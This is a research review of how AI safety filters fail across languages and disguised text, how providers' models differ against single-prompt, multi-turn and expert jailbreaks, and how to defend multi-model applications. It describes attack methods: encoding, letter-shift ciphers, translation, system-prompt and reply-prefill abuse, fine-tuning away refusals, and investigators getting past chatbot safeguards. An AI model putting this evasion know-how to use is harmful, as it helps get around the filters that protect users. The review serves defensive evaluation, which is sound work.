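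*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests how safety filters for agents behave across languages. Its benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 labelled agent actions, 868 harmless and 352 unsafe. The actions come from agents working on 58 user requests about banking, travel, messaging and office work. The researchers translated only the requests, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the rest of each record unchanged.

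Some filters are erratic enough to change a verdict for no good reason. The researchers therefore also tested a version in which only the spacing of the request differed, and subtracted its effect:

language effect = share of verdicts changed by translation − share changed by spacing

This control was necessary, because the spacing alone changed 12.7% of the verdicts of one model, gpt-oss-120b. Six English rewordings of each request showed whether any new wording would have the same effect as a new language. (The 19 filters in the study include a control copy of one filter, and gpt-oss-120b ran only on the English versions.)

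Among the nine filters with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average language effect was 1.5 percentage points in French and 4.4 in the rarest of the five languages. Rewording in English had an effect of at most 1.4 points on any general-purpose model. Error rates are more informative than changed verdicts, because a changed verdict can be a corrected mistake. The table gives the largest change in any tested language.

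| Filter | Recall, English | False-positive rate, English | Largest fall in recall (points) | Largest rise in false positives (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 17.2% | 7.4 | None |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.4% | 26.2% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 30.3% | None | 2.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 33.8% | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (three languages) | 98.8% | 7.2% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
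| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 1.2% | None | None |

The 7.4-point fall in recall means Nemotron Nano missed 26 more of the 352 unsafe actions, and the 5-point rise in false-positive rate means Nemotron 3.5 blocked 43 more of the 868 harmless ones. Every statistically significant fall in recall was in a filter with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In larger filters, only the false-positive rate changed significantly, and the frontier models moved by about a point at most. The choice of filter mattered far more than the language, since the gap in recall between Nemotron Nano and Gemini in English was about six times the largest loss from translation.

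The four filters built to check agents changed their verdicts most after translation. One of them, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in one language, but translation did not clearly reduce the share of harmful actions it caught. In English it blocked 44% of harmless actions, and translation lowered that rate by 4 to 8 points.

The pattern by size is less certain than the number of verdicts suggests, because all the actions come from 58 requests. Translating one request for a hotel recommendation into Turkish made the filter TS-Guard block 92% of the request's 26 actions, up from 12%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat different runs of the same request as separate evidence.

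Gemini's verdicts were stable across languages because it could evidently reach them from the agent's record alone. When the researchers withheld the user's request, it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. Its verdicts might be less stable when safety depends on the request, as when a transfer to a stranger is safe only if the user asked for it.

In about 60% of the records, the agent restated the request in its own English notes. Some filters changed their verdicts more often in these cases, perhaps because the translated request no longer seemed to match the notes. Others changed more often when the notes did not restate the request, which suggests that they treated the foreign language itself as suspicious. The researchers came up with this explanation only after seeing the results, and it does not show how filters would behave in a real Turkish session, where the agent might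 also write its notes in Turkish.

### When the attack changes language

Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not translate the attacks, so filters could miss more than their results show when the harmful text is in another language. They also did not test users' requests for harmful help, or requests that mix languages.

The loss can be much larger when the filter has to recognise harm in the translated text. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama Guard 3 caught 82% of harmful prompts in English but 33% after translation into one low-resource language. Its prompts were single messages rather than agent actions, and Llama Guard 3 is an older filter, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from LinguaGuardBench.

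*Going PLACES* (2026) compared mixed-language prompts that people had written for image generators with versions in which Google Translate had put the non-English parts into English. The filter ShieldGemma flagged 2.13% of the prompts in English but passed them in their original mixed form. It flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in either form, so at least a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English got through in mixed form. Some of the English flags may be translation or filter errors, so the missed prompts were not necessarily all harmful.

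### Translating everything into English first

A provider could use one English filter for every language by giving it an English translation of each message, while the answering model replies to the original.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested translating posts into English before filtering them, using abusive online posts in 17 languages. In 13 of the 16 languages where the comparison was possible, the best combination of translator and English filter had a higher AUC than the best filter that read the original posts without having trained on similar ones. Against filters that had trained on similar posts in the original language, translation did better in only three of seven languages. Translation is therefore a good substitute for missing training data, but usually not as good as having the data.

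The benefit was also smaller in languages with less text online and in those with worse translations, which is where filters need the most help. Language models with safety training also sometimes refused to translate abusive posts. If the system passes on such a refusal, the filter checks the refusal instead of the post. Extra training on translation reduced these refusals, but it could also make detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

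A translator can also remove evidence of harm without refusing to translate. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built a safety benchmark from Singlish, a Singaporean creole based on English that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They found that most standard translation models either toned down harmful text or mistranslated local slang. They had to give the translation model examples chosen or written by language professionals to get faithful translations. If several filters check the same translation, an error in it can cause them all to miss the harmful text.

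None of this evidence comes from adaptive attackers trying to defeat the translator. Translating live messages also delays every exchange. *CREST* (2025) avoids that delay by translating the filter's training data instead. It sorts 100 languages into groups and trains the filter on 13 well-resourced languages, one or two from each group. The filter then has to apply what it has learned to the other 87.

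### Rewriting and decoding

A rewriting filter reduces a message to a plain statement of what the user wants, whereas translation tries to preserve the whole message. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) had a model restate each input as a plain English instruction. The answering model responded to the restatement first. If it refused, the user got the refusal, and otherwise the model answered the original message. The model thus decides whether to refuse based on English text, and refusals tend to be strongest in English.

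On GPT-4o, rewriting cut the attack success rate from 44% to 6%, while the false-positive rate rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative, had a similar attack success rate of 7% but wrongly refused 42% of harmless inputs. Rewriting takes more computation, because a harmless message can require four model calls instead of one: a restatement, a trial answer, a check for refusal and the real answer.

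The attacks in this test hid their instructions in images, so the results don't show how well rewriting would work on translated text. The rewriting model has to understand a message before it can restate it, and in another part of the study, models properly understood only 45% of written instructions in two low-resource languages. Making a model check the intent of a request before it answers can also make it more cautious with harmless requests, as Ceccatelli and colleagues found with spoken requests.

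Yang and colleagues' system, DecipherGuard, instead tries to undo particular disguises before Llama Guard 3 checks the message. It decodes a common text encoding, translates one low-resource language into English, and tries every shift of a cipher that moves each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet. The researchers also trained Llama Guard further on examples of the attacks. The table gives recall.

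| Form of the attack | Llama Guard 3 alone | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Letter-shift cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Translated text | 32.7% | 76.3% |
| All ten attack types | 57.7% | 94.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the training. Decoding alone raised recall across the ten attack types from 57.7% to 76.2%, while training alone raised it to 92.3%. Adding decoding to the trained filter raised recall by less than two percentage points. The training took 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

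The false-positive rate rose from 0.13% to 1.12%, but the researchers measured it only on harmless prompts in plain English. The extra training used only attacks. A filter trained that way without the decoding step could score well by flagging every message in the low-resource language as an attack, and a test in English would not reveal this.

Decoding could also harm speakers of other languages. In the system Yang and colleagues describe, a harmless message in French would go to the cipher step, which selects the most English-looking of 26 versions and might select a scrambled one. They did not measure this risk or the delay that decoding adds. Their prototype also sends text to Google for translation. This would defeat the system's purpose of keeping customers' messages inside the company, so they recommend a local translator for real use.

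### Training on the way people type

A filter can instead learn to read altered text. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small filter on 464,092 Russian and English examples. These included harmful and harmless messages with random capitals, inserted symbols, Russian words in Latin letters, and text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Altering both kinds of message matters because a filter that saw alterations only in harmful messages might learn to treat the alterations themselves as harmful.

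The table shows how the filter performed on nearly the same 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests in different forms.

| Form of the request | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | 95.9% | 5.3% |
| Latin letters | 91.9% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 87.5% | 26.2% |
| Informal rewording | 69.3% | 10.7% |

The filter's training had included text in Latin letters and text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, but it still wrongly flagged harmless requests in those forms at least twice as often as in ordinary spelling. It had no specific training on the informal rewordings, and it missed almost a third of the harmful requests written that way. Oblakov and colleagues added training data six times and changed the training method once. Each time, the filter either caught more disguised attacks but blocked more harmless disguised messages, or blocked fewer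 harmless messages but missed more attacks.

A larger filter might ease this trade-off. On altered requests of all kinds, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B wrongly flagged 5% and missed 15%, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 13% and missed 13%. But HiveTraceGuard-Pro is less than a tenth the size and had a median delay of 14 milliseconds, compared with 153 for the larger filter. Training the smaller filter took about five and a half hours on one data-centre processor.

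The filter's 99.9% recall on Russian prompt injections is weak evidence because at least 27% of the test overlaps with the training data. Its recall was 91% on 156 injection attempts that the researchers had set aside before development. It also flagged 56% of the 71 harmless replies in that set, many of which were role-play. On two sets of replies used during development, it had flagged 4% and 19% of the harmless ones, so a provider can't assume that a low false-positive rate will carry over to a different style of writing.

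### Retraining on what got through

Training in advance works only against disguises that developers think of. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates a small filter after new attacks or kinds of harmful content get past it in live use.

Each round begins when staff confirm a failure and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training messages, half of them harmless but similar in style or subject. The system keeps every message that the current filter misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some easier ones, and trains a new version of the filter on these and the material from earlier rounds. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time and six hours of training on eight high-end processors. The company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

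The updated filter missed fewer harmful requests and blocked fewer harmless ones. On requests for help with gambling, a subject the old filter had not covered, recall rose from 43% to 99% and the false-positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. On role-play, the old filter caught 97% of attacks but blocked 67% of harmless messages. The new one caught slightly more attacks and blocked 1.7% of harmless messages.

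Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, where two rounds of retraining failed. Ming and colleagues explain that the models that write the training messages are weak in such languages. The system did handle harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, which today's models can evidently imitate well enough. Retraining can therefore adapt a filter to an unfamiliar style quickly, but only if some model can already write convincing examples of it. Retraining also starts only after someone has noticed a failure, and it currently covers single messages and replies, not longer conversations.

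### People who ordinarily mix languages

A filter that treats mixed language as suspicious would flag Maya's question about "la fiesta del sábado", along with much of what a bilingual family writes to its assistant. A filter that checks only the English may miss a harmful phrase in the other language. The remedies above ease this tradeoff only if the filter can interpret the whole message.

An average false-positive rate can hide the cost to these users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in one language and 10% of those that mix languages, and mixed messages make up 5% of harmless traffic. The overall rate is then

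0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

If errors are independent, someone who sends 20 messages that mix languages has an 88% chance of at least one wrongful flag, compared with 18% for someone who sends 20 in one language.

A monitor that counts mixed language as weak evidence, instead of blocking it outright, can still end up flagging harmless users. If 20% of attack messages mix languages and 5% of harmless ones do, one mixed message provides ln(0.20/0.05), or about 1.4 nats, of evidence. If the monitor adds that amount for every mixed message, the total would pass an alarm threshold of 6.8 nats after five messages, even though the later ones add almost no new evidence.

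Developers often lack the data to notice such errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trains its filter on translations in standard scripts, and its instructions for Hindi exclude Hinglish in Latin letters, a common way of writing online. Chua and colleagues tested 13 filters on Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil and found that performance dropped considerably. But about a fifth of their original Singlish examples came from a deliberate search for filter mistakes, so ordinary users would probably encounter fewer errors.

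Building a filter for a specific region helps only if it has enough training data in the region's languages. *LionGuard 2* (2025) tested its filter for Singapore on 391 messages written by native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil, who could mix in slang and other languages. The filter judged 70.6% of them correctly, slightly fewer than the 72.6% for Microsoft's general service, Azure AI Content Safety. LionGuard 2's developers attribute its middling results in Tamil to limited training data.

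Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest separate thresholds for each language as one possible remedy, but have not tested it. A provider would need harmless and harmful examples in every language, and a sentence that mixes languages would still not fit any one threshold. Attackers could also choose whichever language had the most lenient threshold. They can switch languages easily, while a family that has to write in standard English would find its assistant less useful.

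A provider could instead send messages in unfamiliar language to a stronger filter, without counting the language as evidence against the user. This would cost more per message, but the extra delay need not be large. In Oblakov and colleagues' comparison, the larger filter produced fewer false positives and took about 140 milliseconds longer.

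## How much providers' models differ under attack

An attack that almost always fails against one provider's model may almost always succeed against another's. The difference comes partly from the models themselves and partly from the filters, settings and interfaces that providers put around them.

### Fifteen closed models, two tests

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Customers can use closed models but not download them. The study used 30,090 single prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for nine of the models.

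| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

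The other six, four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%.

The models rank very differently on the single-prompt and multi-turn tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate on single prompts but the lowest on multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted both well, though its multi-turn rate was five times its single-prompt rate. GPT-5.4 resisted single prompts nearly as well as Opus, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it about twice as often as against its smaller versions.

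A multi-turn attacker could always open with the most effective single prompt, so extra turns can't by themselves make a model harder to attack. The lower multi-turn success rates for the three Nova models must therefore come from differences between the two sets of attacks. The single prompts succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn attacks covered subjects such as murder and extracting the system prompt. Because the two sets differ, the 55-point rise for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't measure the effect of the extra turns alone.

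Attack success depended far more on the model than on the attack strategy. The five multi-turn strategies had average success rates between 20% and 30% across all the models. But for any one strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

The large gaps between models are too big to be chance, but many of the small ones could be. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, so a rate of 12% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because each conversation included nearly five attacks on average, and these are unlikely to be independent. The eight models with the lowest multi-turn rates are therefore hard to rank.

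The rates also aren't estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Cisco's researchers deliberately included prompts that tend to work, and Conley and Chang relied on existing labels of success without rechecking them. They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would add. Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model. That may be right, but it is also an argument for buying Cisco's own product, AI Defense. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study.

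### Three rules for reviewing a model

Conley and Chang propose three rules for organisations that release or buy models:

1. Publish the ASR for each of the five multi-turn strategies with every release, as well as the overall figure.
2. Hold a deployment for review if the ASR rises by more than three percentage points on any of the three most successful prompt techniques or the three most vulnerable kinds of content.
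3. Review by hand any model whose single-prompt and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

The three-point limit is too tight. Conley and Chang chose it to exceed the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-prompt ASR, which was 2.1 points, but it applies to comparisons of two releases on one technique or kind of content, which use far fewer prompts. With 200 prompts and an ASR of 30%, for example, the margin of error would be about six points for each release and about nine for the difference between them, if the estimates were independent. Testing both releases on the same prompts would reduce the noise, but many holds would still be false alarms.

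The 15-point rule is useful for identifying models whose single-prompt score is misleading. It flagged eight of the 15 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and both versions of Grok. But it also flagged Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR, and it would not flag a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests. A buyer who adopts the rule therefore also needs a limit on the multi-turn ASR itself.

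### Comparisons of newer models

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested more recent models on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and with cyberattacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an experienced attacker. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject area. The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks they found and the estimated cost of finding one by random search.

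| Model | Among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The differences seem to persist from one release to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks in the test. The expert had found ten in biology on Grok 4.3 and found none there on Grok 4.5. In each of the other areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

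A model that scores zero may still be vulnerable to many jailbreaks. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss every one of them about 5% of the time. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000. The automated judge also missed 23.6% of the successful answers that people had identified. An attack that worked every time would therefore score about 76% on average, barely enough to count as universal. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, though they acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

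The tests also used only harmful requests, so a model could do well partly by refusing too much. In July, Anthropic had not yet loosened the biology filter on Fable 5. That can't explain the zero for cyberattacks, but it means the biology result is for a stricter configuration than the one customers got from August.

In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models were released in November 2026. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%. These gaps are much smaller than those between the two companies' models in FAR.AI's test, but Gray Swan counted individual successes instead of universal jailbreaks, so the figures don't show that Google has caught up. In a public contest Gray Swan held in November 2026, the success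 rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

Even the better-protected products can fail against a patient person. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms responded with safeguards such as refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques and obtained a feasible plan for a physical attack from each platform in under 12 hours. The test can't rank the four platforms because GAO does not reveal which result belongs to which, and the plans concerned different kinds of attack.

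### A model that refused every direct request

A model's refusals of direct harmful requests are a poor guide to how it behaves under attack. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through its developer's service in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request made directly. Three simple attacks then succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area, and the answers were nearly as capable as the model's normal work. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes.

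The cloud company Ubicloud got almost the opposite result with public benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 84.4 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests and 93.5 for resisting jailbreaks. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ubicloud's jailbreak test used two automated methods published long ago, while Struppek and colleagues chose attacks they expected to work. A buyer who read only the benchmark would greatly overestimate the model's safety against a jailbreak already circulating on social media.

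The danger of a jailbreak also depends on what the model can do. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. That lag limits the harm from any one jailbreak, but the estimate applies only to that spring, and people can keep using the downloaded weights indefinitely.

### Policies and training

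Providers can differ at nearly every stage of protection. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists training-data filtering, later safety training, monitoring, access control and pre-release testing. Most comparisons measure only the combined effect of these safeguards, so the evidence for any single cause of a difference is usually indirect.

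Models may differ partly because companies want them to refuse different things. If one company permits profanity and another forbids it, a judge that counts profanity as a failure will score their models differently even when both behave as intended. This could explain part of the spread in Cisco's single-prompt test, in which 26% of attempts to obtain profanity succeeded. Companies also disagree about security work. Fireworks AI advertises in *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* that the model refused none of 840 tasks involving real software vulnerabilities. A customer who repairs software would welcome this, but a stricter provider might see it as a gap in protection.

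But policies can't explain the largest differences, because those differences persist on requests that every major provider forbids. FAR.AI had experts review many of its requests to remove those with an obvious legitimate use. The experts disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, but even there every model refused almost all direct requests. The models differed in whether they still refused when the requests used a jailbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that similarly covers only harms that are almost universally condemned, so policy should influence its rankings less.

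Refusal training is a better-supported cause of these differences. Testers can compare open-weight models more directly because they can run them without the developer's filters. In Ubicloud's benchmarks, the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored over 99 out of 100 for resisting prompt injection, but a third, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored only 59. If Ubicloud ran all three the same way, most of that gap must come from the models themselves.

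Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, also points to training. According to Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails*, the researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts and ran nearly 500 adaptive conversations. The average ASR rose from the low teens for single prompts to over 60% for conversations, and the highest multi-turn rate was 92.78%, for Mistral Large-2. The researchers linked the size of the rise to the priorities developers described. One developer said it left safety tuning to its customers, while another described "rigorous safety protocols".

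Cisco reports the same pattern in its study of closed models. The gap between attack success rates in conversations and on single prompts was wider for companies that publicly emphasise capability and narrower for those that emphasise safety. This is weak evidence about training because it relies on what companies say about themselves. The study also covered only five companies, and attacks on Amazon's models succeeded more often with single prompts than in conversations, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on company priorities.

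More capable models do not seem to be much harder to jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that scores on capability benchmarks correlated only weakly with resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so capability would account for about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Davies credits the improvements in resistance to engineering work instead. Within six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, though testers eventually broke every system.

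A model's ability to recover hidden meanings can help an attacker. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) examined 41 ways in which a model might act on an instruction it had only inferred. The tests, from August and September 2025, used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and the small model Phi-3. Schwarz measured separately how often a model recovered a hidden meaning and how often it then produced something like a working implementation. Configurations that recovered the meaning better could also be more likely to act on it, unless a safeguard intervened at that point. There were exceptions, and the models are now old. Outcomes also varied between providers, which Schwarz considers consistent with differences in their text processing and safety systems. Schwarz could see only the outputs, so could not confirm this, and doesn't treat the results as a ranking.

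### Filters and reasoning settings

Someone testing a closed model through its provider's service usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. The clearest sign that filters matter is the difference between two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, Sol refused only 59% of cybersecurity jailbreaks without production filters. FAR.AI tested Sol through OpenAI's service and found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in 1,500 attempts. This suggests that Sol's good result in the second test depended on more than the model's own refusals. The comparison can't show how much the filters contributed, because the attacks were different and a jailbreak that works on half of all requests would not count as universal.

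*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its test, attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. It also says that every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack with existing defences. The weaker results could plausibly be due to companies neglecting those defences, but FAR.AI could not see inside the companies' systems to check which defences each one used.

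Comparisons between closed and open models depend heavily on filters. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without safety filters, because an attacker could use each kind of model that way. A lower score for an open model may therefore be due to the lack of a filter rather than poor training.

Reasoning settings control how much a model reasons before it answers. Cisco's results for Grok 4.1 Fast are the most direct evidence for any of these causes, because the two versions differed only in this setting. Turning reasoning on was associated with a fall in multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47%, and a fall of almost a third in single-prompt ASR. Timm and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning gives a model more chance to detect that a request is deceptive, and gives any monitor that reads the reasoning more to examine. Cisco's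 figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and they come from one model.

However, reasoning doesn't account for most of the difference between companies. Even with reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast had the third-highest multi-turn ASR of the 15. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels, but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which it began testing at a medium level. Still, customers who turn reasoning off to save time or money may weaken a safeguard without knowing it. Conley and Chang want providers to publish the safety effects of such settings alongside their capability scores.

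### Interfaces, updates and hosts

A programming interface can give customers, and therefore attackers, more control than a chat site does. Two of the three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro used access to the system prompt, and one of these also used a feature that lets customers write the beginning of the model's reply. These two attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The third used only an ordinary user message and succeeded every time, so removing those features would not have protected this model. These features might matter more on a model that resists ordinary messages.

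Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own examples, gives an attacker even more control because it can change what the model refuses. *Illusory Safety* (2025), an earlier FAR.AI study, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open DeepSeek model could all be fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models are old, but the risk is a reason to test a model's fine-tuning service separately from its standard version.

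A provider can also change a model's safeguards without changing its name. Anthropic did this when it loosened Fable 5's biology filter, and customers knew because the company announced the change. Smaller changes to a filter or system prompt may go unannounced, and a customer would notice only if the model began to behave differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Timm and colleagues wrote new versions of well-known attacks because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of the originals.

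Frequent fixes quickly make comparisons outdated, and they can distort a ranking if testers evaluate one provider's model before a fix and another's after one. None of this shows how common unannounced changes are. To find out, someone would have to send the same attacks to the same named model every few weeks, repeating them enough times to tell a real change from random variation in its responses.

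The company that hosts an open-weight model may not be the one that developed it. Two hosts can run identical weights with different filters, default system prompts and interface features. Some also compress the weights to save memory, which can slightly alter the model's answers. These differences could plausibly change the attack success rate, but the available results don't show by how much. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the developer's own service, while Ubicloud ran different tests, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to hosting. Measuring the effect of hosting would require sending the same attacks to the same weights on several hosts.

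Hosts may also run different versions of the weights. Struppek and colleagues note that a developer cannot patch downloaded copies of an open model. The developer can release a corrected version, but each host decides whether and when to switch. Fireworks AI now offers a version called DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, apparently dated three months after FAR.AI's test. Two customers who believe they are using DeepSeek V4 Pro may therefore have different models as well as different filters.

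## Designing one defence for several models

An application may use more than one model, for example by sending simple questions to a cheap one or switching to another provider's model when the first is overloaded. The easiest defence to build is one safety filter with one threshold in front of all of them, but the models refuse in different ways, have different built-in filters and respond differently to the same protective instructions.

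### What breaks behind a common filter

The application first has to recognise that a model has refused. When a classifier on one of Anthropic's recent models blocks a request, the application gets a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Google's interface returns a 400 error instead, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Refusals can also take different forms within one provider. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a response marked as a refusal, a 400 error, and a refusal in ordinary text, which a program can't easily tell from an answer.

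A program that treats every error as an outage will send a request blocked by one provider's filter to another provider's model. A program that counts only marked refusals will underestimate how often people attack models that don't mark them. Anthropic advises applications to reset the conversation after a classifier interrupts a reply. A company that follows this advice needs to store the earlier turns elsewhere, or a filter that reads the whole session will lose them just after the first clear sign of trouble.

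A provider's built-in filters can leave gaps. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes permanent protections in Gemini models against severe harms such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and adjustable filters for other content. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later. A company that had relied on another provider to block hate speech could lose that protection by switching to one of these models. Where the company's own filter and the provider's cover the same subject, together they can block more harmless requests than either would alone. If each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless chemistry questions, together they block between 2% and 4%, depending on how many of the same questions both block.

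Safeguards written as instructions to a model are especially hard to reuse. *AEGIS* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to automatically improve a prompt for detecting injections. The resulting prompt had a recall of 84% on that model but only 15% on GPT-4.1-nano, from the same company. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, its recall was 98%.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tested whether an attacker's text could make models misreport the verdict of a solver, a program that checks logical formulas. The table shows how often the attack worked before and after the researchers added a system prompt that told the model to trust only the solver.

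| Model | Without the protective prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma | 81% | 14% |
| Llama | 54% | 24% |
| gpt-oss | 91% | 26% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Llama were almost equally vulnerable at first, but with the defensive prompt, Llama was four times as vulnerable as DeepSeek-R1. A company therefore can't use a model's unprotected score to predict how much a prompt will help. Among newer models given the protective system prompt from *SafeRedirect* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe replies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 17.0% of the time and MiniMax M2.7 26.7%.

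A defence's effect on ordinary work also varies between models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line agents against injections hidden in files and other material. On tasks where attacks often succeeded, reminding the agent after every step to obey only the user's original request cut the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. With the reminders, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed its real task 42 percentage points more often, but Gemma 3 12B did so 17 points less often.

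They also tried having each model paraphrase outside text before acting on it. This lowered ASR on average but raised it by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points on Qwen2.5-14B. The increases could be due to chance, especially since the protected and unprotected runs covered partly different tasks. They are still a reason to test a safeguard on each model before relying on it.

### An average that hides the weaker model

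Suppose a filter catches 80% of attacks. Of those that get past it, model A falls for 5% and model B for 40%.

ASR on A = 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

ASR on B = 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%

If B is a fallback that serves a random tenth of the traffic, the average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%

That figure makes the product look nearly as safe as A alone, even though B accounts for almost half of the successful attacks. An attacker can get B's full 8% success rate if the application lets users choose the model or switches to B whenever A refuses. Even an attacker with no control over the routing has an 88% chance of reaching B at least once in 20 tries. The company should therefore judge the product by the weakest route an attacker can choose, as well as by the average.

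### Three designs compared

A common outer layer can apply the same filter, tool rules and log to every model. It can also convert each provider's refusals into a single format, and it gives a new model some protection from the first day. The shared log is particularly valuable because a conversation may move from one provider's model to another's halfway through, and each provider would then see only part of a slow attack.

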